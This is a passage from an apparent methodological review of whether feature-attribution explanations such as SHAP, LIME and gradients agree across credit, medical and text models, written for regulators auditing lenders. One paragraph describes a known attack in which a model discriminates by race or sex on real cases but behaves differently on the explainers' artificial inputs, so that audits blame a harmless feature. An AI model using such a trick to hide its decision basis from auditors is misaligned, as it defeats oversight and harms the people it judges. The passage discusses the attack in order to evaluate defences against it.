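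Their test is not quite fair to SHAP, however. It shifts each feature by a fixed amount and measures the response, which is roughly what LIME's weights estimate, whereas SHAP measures how far a feature has moved the output from the average. An applicant with the average income gets an attribution of 0 for income, even if the model adds 2 points for every thousand pounds. SHAP can therefore fail the test while describing the model correctly.

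The third row matters most to an auditor because it shows that classifiers can share an explanation and still behave differently. For wine, one in seven pairs of classifiers with the same top feature responded to it in opposite directions.

An auditor can check whether an explainer is insensitive to the model by training one model with postcode and one without. She could confirm that shuffling postcodes changes only the first model's predictions, and then run the explainer on both. If postcode ranks equally high for the two models, agreement between the stand-in and the target under that explainer is no evidence that the target uses postcode. Conditional SHAP could easily fail this check.

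### Judging explanations without a correct answer

In a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Elangovan and Ting argue more broadly that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method, because stability is a property of the model and the method together.

Researchers trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five diagnoses, and all three performed almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect). For each network, they compared heat maps from before and after fine-tuning, a last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that every network had classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes could not explain the changes. They scored each pair of heat maps by the overlap between the two highlighted regions as a share of the total area the regions covered together.

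| Network | Overlap under LayerCAM | Overlap under Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable under one method and DenseNet201 under the other. The paper describes this as a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 comes last both times. Three networks and two closely related methods are a small basis for a general rule, and the experiment compares each network only with itself. Still, the choice of method matters equally for transfer between models, so an auditor who finds that two models' rankings agree under LIME can't claim that they agree in general.

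Elangovan and Ting answer three objections. The first is that one well-chosen method is enough, and they reply that there is no accepted rule for choosing it. The second is that unstable explanations don't matter as long as the model stays accurate, but they think clinicians will not trust a system whose reasons keep changing. The third, and best, is that different methods measure different things and so should disagree. They accept this and take it as a reason to report at least two methods. An auditor who does so still has to decide what a disagreement means, because interventional and conditional SHAP, for example, may both be correct even when they disagree about postcode.

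*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a way to score explanations without relying on another explanation method. AXE treats an explanation as good if its highest-ranked features are enough to predict the model's output. For each case, AXE takes the explanation's top few features, finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and predicts that the model gave this case the same label it gave most of them. The score is the share of the model's labels that AXE predicts correctly.

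AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs, which makes it hard to fool. In a known attack, a model decides real cases by race or sex but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so these methods attribute its decisions to a harmless feature. In ten versions of this attack, built with credit and criminal justice data, AXE scored the true explanation above the false one every time, for example 0.99 to 0.69 on a manipulated German credit model. Two older measures, which alter features and check how the output changes, failed in half of their tests.

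A serious objection to AXE is that, like conditional SHAP, it gives credit to features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. With the duplicated column, an explanation that includes only the unused copy scores exactly as well as one that includes only the copy in use.

Imbalanced labels are another difficulty. Rawal and colleagues expect uninformative explanations to score about 0.5, but if a lender approves 95% of applicants, almost any feature will predict about 95% of the labels. In their tests, explanations that highlighted neither the true feature nor a decoy scored between 0.53 and 0.79.

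In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) say that explanations should reveal the differences between models that make similar predictions in different ways. But AXE uses only the labels a model assigns, so if two models label every record the same way, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both, however differently they work.

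An auditor who holds only the lender's past decisions could still use AXE. She could score her stand-in's explanations against those decisions to learn whether the stand-in's top features predict them.

### What must match before two models are compared

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a comparison between two models, four conditions matter most:

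- The reference data must be the same. In the points model, an applicant on £30,000 gets −20 for income if the average in the reference data is £40,000, and −4 if it is £32,000.
- The outputs must be on the same scale. Many credit models add up features as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of repayment, and then convert the total to a probability. A rise in log-odds from 0 to 2 takes the probability from 50% to 88%, but a rise from 4 to 6 only takes it from 98.2% to 99.8%. A feature that varies mainly among very safe applicants can therefore rank high on one scale and low on the other.
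- The algorithm must be the same, including the way it removes features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, has two modes and that recent releases default to the interventional one. The other mode uses the structure of the trees to imitate conditioning, so comparing its results for a tree model with interventional results for a neural network would mix two definitions. Conditional SHAP also requires the same list of features, since adding the unused BMI changed the other attributions in Chen and colleagues' test. The estimation method has to match as well, because, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains, the conditional expectations are hard to estimate.
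- The difference between the models must be larger than the sampling noise, which repeated runs on each model reveal. For conditional importance averaged over a dataset, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides confidence intervals, which two existing software packages for this kind of analysis lack. These intervals reflect the uncertainty for one fitted model, and do not show how much the attributions would change if the developer trained it again.

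## Why models that predict alike can rank features differently

Premise 2, that models with the same answers rely on the same features, is safe to assume when two models give identical scores on every possible input. Integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance then give both models identical attributions, provided the auditor uses the same reference data and random draws for both, because these methods depend only on how a model's outputs vary with its inputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves this for a broad class of methods that remove features and measure how the output changes.

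They also prove an approximate version. For two models *f* and *g* with *d* features, the interventional SHAP values of any applicant *x* satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(\phi_i^f(x)-\phi_i^g(x)\bigr)^2}\;\le\;2\sqrt{d}\,\max_{z}|f(z)-g(z)|$$

If two models' scores never differ by more than 5 points, their SHAP values for any one feature can't differ by more than 10 points, because each SHAP value is an average of differences between two expected scores.

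The maximum covers every possible input *z*, and an auditor can't check them all. Suppose two models agree perfectly on realistic applicants, but 30% of the applicants that SHAP creates are unrealistic. The expected probabilities SHAP uses can then differ by up to 0.3. For conditional SHAP, the maximum covers only realistic inputs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these worst-case limits are often far too pessimistic, but without them the auditor has no guarantee.

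If two models predict alike but have different interventional SHAP values, they must score some applicants differently, unless the explainer uses more than the models' outputs. These may be real applicants who get the same decision from both models despite different scores, or applicants who don't appear in the data.

### One function, two explanations

To remove a feature, the older mode of TreeSHAP follows both branches wherever the tree splits on that feature and weights each branch by the share of training records that went that way. The result therefore depends on how the tree arranges its splits as well as on its outputs.

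Suppose a model gives everyone 600 points, plus 100 for an above-average income and another 100 for living in an area with few defaults. Half of applicants have each advantage, and 90% of those with one also have the other. Someone with both scores 800, which is 100 above the average score. Two decision trees can give every applicant these same scores, even if one splits on income first and the other splits on area first.

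| | Income | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Older TreeSHAP, tree that splits on income first | +70 | +30 |
| Older TreeSHAP, tree that splits on area first | +30 | +70 |
| Interventional SHAP, either tree | +50 | +50 |

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* reports the same kind of reversal for two trees that fit their data almost equally well at each split. It also shows that the older mode doesn't converge to either interventional or conditional SHAP, even on very large datasets. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's attribution has opposite signs in two trees that compute the same function. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the interventional mode, but if a lender provides a finished SHAP report, the auditor needs to ask which mode produced it.

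### The same decisions from different scores

Two models can make the same decision about every possible applicant and still rank features in opposite orders. Suppose both models below approve anyone who scores at least 650.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, homeowner | 710 | 705 |
| Clean record, tenant | 700 | 660 |
| Past default, homeowner | 610 | 645 |
| Past default, tenant | 600 | 600 |

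Suppose two models approve every applicant with a clean record and refuse everyone else. Model A adds 100 points to an applicant's score for a clean record and 10 for owning a home, while Model B adds 60 and 45. If 90% of applicants have clean records and half own homes, the average absolute SHAP values in Model A are 18 for a clean record and 5 for home ownership. In Model B they are 10.8 and 22.5, so home ownership ranks first even though it never changes a decision.

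The disagreement disappears if the auditor explains the models' decisions instead of their scores. The two models then compute the same yes/no function, so SHAP attributes both models' decisions entirely to the clean record. If an auditor can get only labels from the target model, she should explain her stand-in's labels rather than its scores, because otherwise she may find a difference that doesn't affect who gets a loan.

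### Many models fit the same data

The remaining possibility is that the models score real applicants almost identically but treat unusual combinations of features differently. There is often a lot of room for this, because very different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose loss *L* is within a tolerance ε of the best model *M\**:

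$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{M : L(M) \le L(M^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

The analyst chooses the class of models and the tolerance, and a larger tolerance admits more models. Two admitted models can still disagree on individual cases. If two credit models each misjudge 10% of applicants, with no overlap, they disagree on 20% of applicants. Thackshanaramana therefore distinguishes models that are equally accurate from models that give the same answers, and premise 2 concerns only the latter.

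Correlated features make it easy to build models that are nearly equivalent in both senses. Take two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, measured in standard deviations from their means, with a correlation of 0.95. They might be two measures of an applicant's debts. Consider the models

$$f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

The predictions of *f* and *g* each have a variance of 0.991, and their covariance is 0.959, so they correlate at 0.959/0.991, or about 0.97. Yet under interventional SHAP, $x_1$ is nine times as important as $x_2$ in *f*, and the ratio is reversed in *g*.

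The next table shows how much this depends on the correlation between the features. The decisions column assumes that the features follow a normal distribution and that the lender approves everyone with an above-average score. The last column gives the increase in mean squared error over the best possible model, assuming that the true outcome is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 1. This increase is the same for *f* and *g*.

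| Correlation between features | Correlation between predictions | Applicants who get different decisions | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 43% | 32% |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 28% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4% | 0.3% |

The SHAP ranking is reversed in every row, but the models' predictions are close enough to call alike only in the last two. Even at a correlation of 0.95, the models disagree about one applicant in twelve, so an auditor with access to the target's decisions could tell them apart. As the correlation rises, the disagreements disappear but the ranking stays reversed.

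The two models differ most for someone with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. If she is two standard deviations above the mean on $x_1$ and two below on $x_2$, *f* gives her 1.6 and *g* gives her −1.6. With a correlation of 0.95, such people practically never occur, so we can't tell from real data which model is right about them, but interventional SHAP routinely creates inputs like these.

Conditional SHAP shrinks the difference without removing it. The average absolute attributions in *f* are about 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0.39 for $x_2$, and in *g* these values are swapped. The ranking still reverses, but an auditor who looked at the values would see that the two features are nearly tied in both models.

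The example is a variant of one from Miroshnikov and colleagues with two nearly identical features. They also show that the gap in interventional attributions has no upper limit. A model can multiply the tiny difference between two such features by a large number. Its predictions stay close to zero, while one feature gets a huge positive attribution and the other a huge negative one.

### Why training can pick either feature

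A model like *f* could exist without any training procedure producing it. Caraker and colleagues suggest how gradient boosting could produce one-sided models. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. When two features are correlated, the one the first tree picks absorbs most of the signal they share, leaving the other with little to add. If the features are equally useful, the choice may depend on which records the software happened to sample. A random forest builds its trees separately, so the two features should end up with similar importance.

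This would explain why a regulator's random forest and a lender's boosted model could divide importance differently among features even if both were trained on the same records. But the effect in boosting is much weaker than the theory predicts. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the formula 1/(1 − ρ²) implies that the leading feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In the experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

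Ordinary linear regression gives more stable rankings. The variance of the estimated difference between the two weights is about 2σ²/(*n*(1 − ρ)), where σ² is the noise variance and *n* is the number of records. Suppose the true weights are 0.55 and 0.45, the correlation ρ is 0.95 and the noise variance is 1. If a lender and a regulator each fit a regression to their own 1,000 records, they rank the features in opposite orders about 43% of the time. With 10,000 records each, this falls to 11%, and with 100,000 it practically never happens. More data doesn't help if the true weights are exactly equal, because either order is then equally likely at any sample size.

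### A proof that no single ranking fits every model

If accurate models rank features differently, one might hope for some compromise ranking that is right for all of them. Caraker and colleagues prove that there isn't one. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
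- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem has one condition, called the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. When this holds, no ranking can be at once faithful to every model, stable and complete.

The models *f* and *g* show why. A complete ranking must put either $x_1$ or $x_2$ first, and a stable one must put the same feature first for both models. If that feature is $x_1$, the ranking is not faithful to *g*, which gives $x_2$ the larger attribution. If it is $x_2$, the ranking is not faithful to *f*.

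This proof works for any two models that rank a pair of features differently, regardless of accuracy or correlation. Accuracy and correlation matter for the separate claim that good models rank features differently. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them as inputs to a model that ranks one higher gives an equally accurate model that ranks the other higher. *g* is related to *f* by the same swap.

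Features are rarely exactly interchangeable, but near-optimal models can still rank them differently. If two features have true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.95, making the weights equal adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. Any error tolerance above 0.001 therefore allows models that reverse the ranking.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The core theorem uses no assumptions beyond the Rashomon property. Their wider framework, with 305 checked theorems and lemmas, uses 16 further assumptions. Translating the framework into Lean exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of these assumptions. Lean confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models. One assumption, the rule for how boosting allocates splits, overstated the effect in the experiments.

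The solution is to give up completeness and report a partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. Caraker and colleagues recommend training around 25 models and averaging their attributions, so that interchangeable features tie. In their example, a lender would tell a refused applicant that her income and her debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main reasons, instead of naming whichever one ranked higher in a particular training run.

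Averaging feature importance across models is a sensible way to describe what accurate models have in common, but the regulator wants to know what one lender's model does. If she averages 25 of her own models and finds income and postcode tied, the lender's model may still rely almost entirely on postcode. She would do better to give up stability, the requirement that a ranking hold across models, because a ranking can then be both complete and faithful to the lender's model.

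The theorem also doesn't show that any given pair of models disagrees. It rules out a single ranking for all models, but the lender's model and the regulator's stand-in might both resemble *f*. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes a set of models and that one trained model has a fixed, reproducible ranking. They nevertheless conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are a coin toss when a proxy such as postcode is correlated with a legitimate feature. That conclusion requires the two features to be almost equally important on average, and it applies to audits of separately trained models, not to running SHAP on the target itself.

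It is also unclear how close the features' effects must be for rankings to flip. A difference of 0.2 stopped the flips in the experiment mentioned earlier, but in another of the paper's experiments, with the same correlation and the same difference, rankings flipped 48% of the time. The threshold probably depends on details such as sample size and noise, so an auditor can't apply a threshold from the paper to her own data.

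### Interactions that a linear model cannot represent

Models can also rank uncorrelated features differently. Thackshanaramana argues that this happens because some types of model can represent interactions and others can't. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For instance, high debts may matter only for people on low incomes.

Suppose half of applicants have low incomes and, independently, half have high debts. A tree gives everyone 700 points, except that people with both problems get 600, and it refuses anyone below 650. A linear model can't reproduce these scores exactly, but suppose one starts at 700, takes off 55 for a low income and 65 for high debts, and refuses anyone below 620. Both models refuse only people with both problems, so they make the same decision about every possible applicant.

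| Applicant with high debts | Tree: income | Tree: debts | Linear model: income | Linear model: debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +37.5 | −12.5 | +27.5 | −32.5 |
| Low income | −37.5 | −37.5 | −27.5 | −32.5 |

In the linear model, high debts count for −32.5 whatever the applicant earns. In the tree, they count for three times as much when her income is low. For the applicant with a high income, the tree ranks income first and the linear model ranks debts first.

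Thackshanaramana turns this argument into a theorem about pairs of models that give the same label to every case in the dataset. According to the theorem, if the true relationship contains an interaction, SHAP rankings agree more closely between two trees than between a tree and a linear model, and the difference never falls below some positive constant, however much data there is. In the proof, the rankings of any two such trees converge as the data grow, so their correlation approaches 1, while the correlation between a tree and a linear model stays below 1 because the linear model lacks the interaction.

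Equal labels don't guarantee the first step. Models A and B in the earlier example can both be written as small trees, and they give the same label to every possible applicant, yet their average rankings are opposite. More data with matching labels would not bring their scores together. The scores would converge if training drove both trees towards the true probability of repayment, but that is a separate assumption. Small errors in labelling don't guarantee it, because many different scores produce the same labels.

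Explaining labels instead of scores, as the formal definitions do, would repair this step but remove the gap that the theorem is meant to establish. If two models give the same labels to practically everyone, the conditional attributions of those labels are practically the same. This is true of any two such models, including a tree and a linear model, so their attributions would converge too. The proof therefore fails whether the attributions explain scores or labels.

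The theorem's requirement that both models assign the same labels also raises a problem. The proof's example of an interaction is a rule that approves a case when the product of two features exceeds a threshold. According to the proof, no linear model can represent this rule. With enough data, a linear model would therefore get some labels wrong that an accurate tree gets right, so the two would not count as equivalent and the theorem would not apply to them.

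The gap can remain even if the true relationship has no interactions, because a linear model can't represent a curve. Thackshanaramana wrongly claims that the gap vanishes in this case, on the grounds that trees and linear models can then represent the same functions. Suppose default risk is high for the youngest and oldest borrowers and low in between, and debts add to it separately, so age and debt don't interact. If ages are spread evenly around the middle, the best linear model gives age a weight of zero, while a tree can rank it first.

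Interactions are a real source of disagreement between feature rankings, although the theorem does not show how large or common that disagreement is. In the paper's experiments, tree models agreed more with each other than with a linear model on cases where all of them predicted the same label. A regulator can check her own records for this source of disagreement by fitting both types of model. If the trees predict clearly better, the data contain curves or interactions that a linear model misses, and she should expect her tree-based explanation to describe a lender's linear scorecard poorly. If they predict equally well, she has removed one reason for the rankings to differ, but correlated features could still reverse them.

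## How far rankings agree when models share training data

The regulator's stand-in would have the best chance of matching the lender's feature ranking if she could train it on the same records as the lender's model. Any difference between the two rankings would then come from the type of model, the randomness in training or the explanation method. Researchers have measured how well rankings agree under these conditions, and Thackshanaramana (2026) is the largest of the studies discussed here.

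### Five models on 24 datasets

The datasets cover 16 fields, including lending, medicine and criminal justice, and have between 4 and 856 features. Thackshanaramana trained three gradient boosting models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression on each dataset, all with default settings. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The four tree models got about 82% of test cases right on average, and the logistic regression got 79%.

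The comparison includes only test cases that all five models labelled the same way, on average 68% of them. For each case, the study computed the SHAP values in every model and then Spearman's rho for all ten pairs of models. This produced 93,510 comparisons, ten for each of 9,351 cases. The average rho for each pair was:

| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
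| XGBoost | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.612 | 0.425 |
| LightGBM | | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.415 |
| CatBoost | | | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.398 |

Mean rho was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Rho fell below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of comparisons, and below 0.3 in 18%. Other linear models behaved like the logistic regression, agreeing well with each other (0.76 to 0.83) and poorly with the trees (0.39 to 0.47).

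At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of all comparisons and in 87.6% of those involving the logistic regression, which implies about 70% for pairs of tree models. So if a regulator correctly guessed that the lender uses a tree model and trained her own on the same records, she would usually get at least one of the three main reasons wrong for a given applicant. She would seldom get all three wrong, since only 8% of all comparisons had no top-three feature in common.

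The averages conceal large differences between datasets. The share of comparisons below 0.5 was 12% for a banknote dataset with 4 features and 61% for a text dataset with 856. In the paper's statistical model, differences between datasets account for about 62% of the variation in rho that the type of model pair doesn't explain. An average of 0.415 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular set of loan records. The regulator would learn more by training several types of model on her own records and comparing their rankings.

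Thackshanaramana attributes the low agreement on wide datasets to interactions between features, which linear models can't represent. But wide datasets also tend to have many unimportant features, which add noise to rho, and their attributions are harder to estimate. For the logistic regression, the study used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. On the text dataset, it estimated 856 attributions from 1,000 samples.

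The study is also a looser test of premise 2 than it looks. The five models gave the same labels on the selected cases, but at least one gave a different label on each of the other 32%, so an auditor with access to the target's decisions could have told many of these models apart. Models that gave the same label could also give different scores, which is enough for their rankings to differ. The study measures how often explanations differ for people about whom the models agree. A refused applicant has good reason to care about that, whether or not the models agree about everyone else.

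### Sex in one model's top three

In a separate dataset, Adult, models use census records to predict whether someone has a high income. Thackshanaramana took 200 people to whom XGBoost and logistic regression gave the same label. The top three features differed for 99.5% of them. XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression on years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex among the top features if she explained the logistic regression, but not if she explained XGBoost.

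A low rank for the "sex" column would not show that XGBoost treats men and women alike. The relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of many married people, so a model can treat men and women differently through that column.

The way the columns were coded may also have caused some of the disagreement. XGBoost's three features are all lists of categories with no natural order, while the logistic regression's are two numbers and a column with two values. Analysts often replace categories with arbitrary numbers, say 1 for divorced and 7 for widowed. A tree can still pick out the married people by splitting the range twice. A linear model gives the whole column one weight, so being widowed has to count seven times as much as being divorced, and the column is of little use. If this happened here, giving each category its own yes/no column might bring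 the two rankings closer. A regulator should try that before attributing the disagreement to the type of model.

The paper's other example is COMPAS, the reoffending model, or rather new models trained on its public data. For one defendant whom all the models considered high-risk, the attributions were:

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 0.29 |
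| Age | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | not in top five |
| Sex | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Race | not in top five | 0.05 |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between these rankings, but ranking the six features by its printed numbers gives about 0.66. By the paper's threshold, that is not substantial disagreement. Still, the main reason given to the defendant would be his record under one model and his age under the other.

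### How much of the gap comes from the type of model

Thackshanaramana ran a second experiment on 20 datasets to rule out training randomness as the cause of the disagreement, using the same training and test records for every model. Feature rankings from pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had a rho of exactly 1.000, while those from XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana treats this as the central result and concludes that "training variance explains nothing".

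Changing the seed affects a model only if training involves random choices. According to its documentation, XGBoost by default uses all the records and all the features for every tree, so the seed should have little or no effect. The two models were almost certainly identical, which would explain why their rankings agreed perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much rankings vary when training does involve chance.

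In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 LightGBM models on scenes from driving videos to identify which road user had caused a car's action, such as steering left. Each model used random subsets of the records and features during training, and all 100 performed within 2% of each other. The researchers then ranked 42 features by SHAP for each scene. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged 0.32 on Kendall's W, which compares many rankings at once and equals 1 if they are all identical.

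W is not directly comparable with rho, but one can convert it. For *m* models without tied ranks, the average rho over all pairs is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With 100 models, a W of 0.32 means an average rho of about 0.31. That is lower than the 0.415 between trees and logistic regression, even though the 100 models differ only in their random choices. The two comparisons use different data, and many of the 42 features probably overlap because they describe the same movements over successive frames. Some models also picked the wrong road user, and W rose to 0.40 among correct predictions. Even so, the perfect agreement between re-seeded XGBoost models clearly does not generalize to all boosted trees.

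Spieker and colleagues are reassured that the models seemed to agree much better on the most important features. They report values of 0.6 to 0.9 for kappa, a score meant to be 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. However, the version of kappa they cite assumes that a random model would call half of all features important. If only the top *k* of 42 features count as important, random rankings score (1 − 2*k*/42)² on average, which is 0.91 for the top feature and 0.58 for the top five. High values for the first few features are therefore no evidence of agreement, though they mean more for longer lists, where the chance level is close to zero.

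The 24-dataset study is also weakened by its use of different SHAP algorithms, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. Random error in KernelSHAP seems to be a small part of the problem, since its variance between runs was 0.007, against 0.145 between models. It would be more serious if TreeSHAP ran in its older mode, because the study would then have compared two ways of removing a feature as well as two types of model. The scale may also have differed. By default, the standard software explains boosted trees in log-odds and random forests in probabilities, which could account for some of the lower agreement between them.

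The paper's check with LIME avoids the first difficulty, because LIME works the same way on every model. On five of the datasets, mean rho under LIME was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between trees and the logistic regression. The gap shrank from 0.261 under SHAP to 0.078, almost entirely because trees and logistic regression agreed better. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's local linear fits, which make all models look more linear. That is plausible, but the gap would also shrink if the two SHAP algorithms had created part of it. Running KernelSHAP on all five models would help distinguish these explanations.

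### Separating the classifier from the importance method

An older study of software defects has a similar but more severe problem. In *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2022) used records from 18 software projects to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They started with six classifiers and dropped one for poor performance, leaving a regularised logistic regression, a neural network, a single decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost. They first removed correlated features, then tuned each classifier and trained it 100 times on resampled data, so that neither redundant features nor one unlucky training run would decide the ranking.

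Many classifiers come with an importance measure of their own, such as the size of the weights in a logistic regression. When Rajbahadur and colleagues ranked the features for each classifier by its own measure, there was no project on which all five agreed about the most important feature. Kendall's W averaged 0.30 over the 18 projects. That is close to the 0.32 of the driving study, but with only five rankings it means an average rho of roughly 0.13. (Five random rankings would have an average W of 0.20.)

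This result doesn't show how much the classifiers disagree, because the importance measure changed along with the classifier. Other comparisons in the study show that the measure matters a great deal. For the decision tree and the neural network, the classifier's own measure usually ranked a different feature first than SHAP or permutation importance did for the same model, but SHAP and permutation importance agreed strongly with each other on almost every project and classifier. Comparing SHAP rankings across the five classifiers would have isolated the effect of the classifier, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The result still shows that an auditor shouldn't compare the weights of her logistic regression directly with the built-in importance scores of a lender's random forest.

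Rajbahadur and colleagues suggest that interactions between features cause the disagreement. In simulated data without interactions, all the classifiers and measures identified the same top three features in the same order. When the researchers added three interactions, the classifiers' own measures had no top feature in common. But the interactions made up only about 0.6% of the variance in the signal, because each had a weight of 1, while the two strongest features had weights of 20 and 10. It is hard to see how such small interactions could displace the strongest feature, and someone should repeat the simulation before auditors rely on it.

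*Role of Classifier in Feature Importance* (Meng, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, uses a design better suited to separating the two effects. It applies four importance measures to five classifiers on four datasets. Meng concludes that the ranking depends on the classifier, especially on how linear it is, and adds that an analyst can get a more desirable ranking by adjusting the classifier's settings. This gives the regulator a reason to fix the settings of her stand-in before she looks at its explanation, because the lender could otherwise fairly ask how many versions she tried before postcode came near the top.

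### Retrained neural networks

Neural networks usually start from random weights and process the training records in random order, so two networks with the same design and data can end up quite different. Thackshanaramana included them in a smaller comparison of three model families:

| Pair of models | Mean rho | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
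| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed only slightly better than a neural network and a model of another type. If the lender uses a neural network, the regulator gains little by training one as well. The paper concedes that this result fits poorly with its claim that the model family determines the explanation, and suggests that random variation in training is a second cause. The figures also depend on the set-up. Linear and tree models averaged 0.525 in this table, 0.415 in the main comparison and 0.369 in the experiment with fixed records.

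Agreement was far lower in the driving study. Spieker and colleagues trained 116 graph neural networks, which process all the road users in a scene together, and kept the 32 that performed within 5% of the best. Kendall's W was 0.07, equivalent to an average rho of 0.04, so one network's full ranking was practically useless for predicting another's.

W doubled to 0.14 when the researchers counted only correct predictions, but this may not reflect better agreement. Random rankings from *m* models have an average W of 1/*m*, so W tends to rise when fewer models are compared. If only one network gets a scene right, W is 1, because a single ranking always agrees with itself. This could explain the maximum of 1.00 among correct predictions, which the researchers interpret as perfect agreement.

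The other evidence on retraining predates 2025 and comes from networks that are small by current standards, so it is now mainly of historical interest, though its methods are still useful. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) added new layers to four early language models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) to classify texts such as film reviews and financial headlines. They trained each classifier twice, with different starting values for the new layers, and the two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts.

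For texts with matching labels, the researchers took the most important quarter of the words in each version. They divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either set, a measure known as Jaccard similarity. Random choices would score about 14%. They then repeated the comparison with a version whose new layers had no training at all. The averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset were:

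| Explanation method | Two trained versions | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

A Jaccard similarity of 65% means that the two versions shared about 79% of their most important words. Under plain gradients, however, a trained classifier agreed with an untrained one just as well as with another trained one, so the agreement must come from something other than what the new layers learned, most likely the language model that both versions shared. SHAP does better on this test, because its agreement fell by more than half when one version was untrained. An auditor comparing two networks built on the same pretrained model could run the same test by adding one model whose new layers are left untrained.

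In 2022, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, examined networks that look for fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They retrained the same network with different seeds or with the training images in a different order. To compare two versions, they trained a simple classifier to guess which version an explanation came from. If the guesses are right half the time, the explanations are indistinguishable and consistency is 1. If they are always right, consistency is 0:

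$$C = 1 - 2\,|\text{accuracy} - 0.5|$$

Consistency was 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for integrated gradients, meaning the simple classifier was correct about 83% and 92% of the time, respectively. Combining three networks into one raised diagnostic accuracy from 76% to 81% but hardly changed the consistency of the explanations.

These scores may overstate the disagreement, because the measure detects any systematic difference, however small. If one network always gave a certain background pixel slightly more importance than the other did, the simple classifier could tell which network produced each explanation, and consistency would be 0 even if the two rankings were otherwise identical. A low score shows that retraining changes the explanations, but not that it changes the regions a doctor would look at.

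Watson and colleagues contrast their networks with support vector machines, an older type of classifier, which scored 0.94 on images of handwritten digits and which they describe as immune to the problem. But training a support vector machine normally means solving a problem with a single best solution, which neither the seed nor the order of the images should affect. As with XGBoost, high agreement under a new seed is weak evidence that a model trained on somewhat different records would have the same explanation.

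### Explanations that work on a second model

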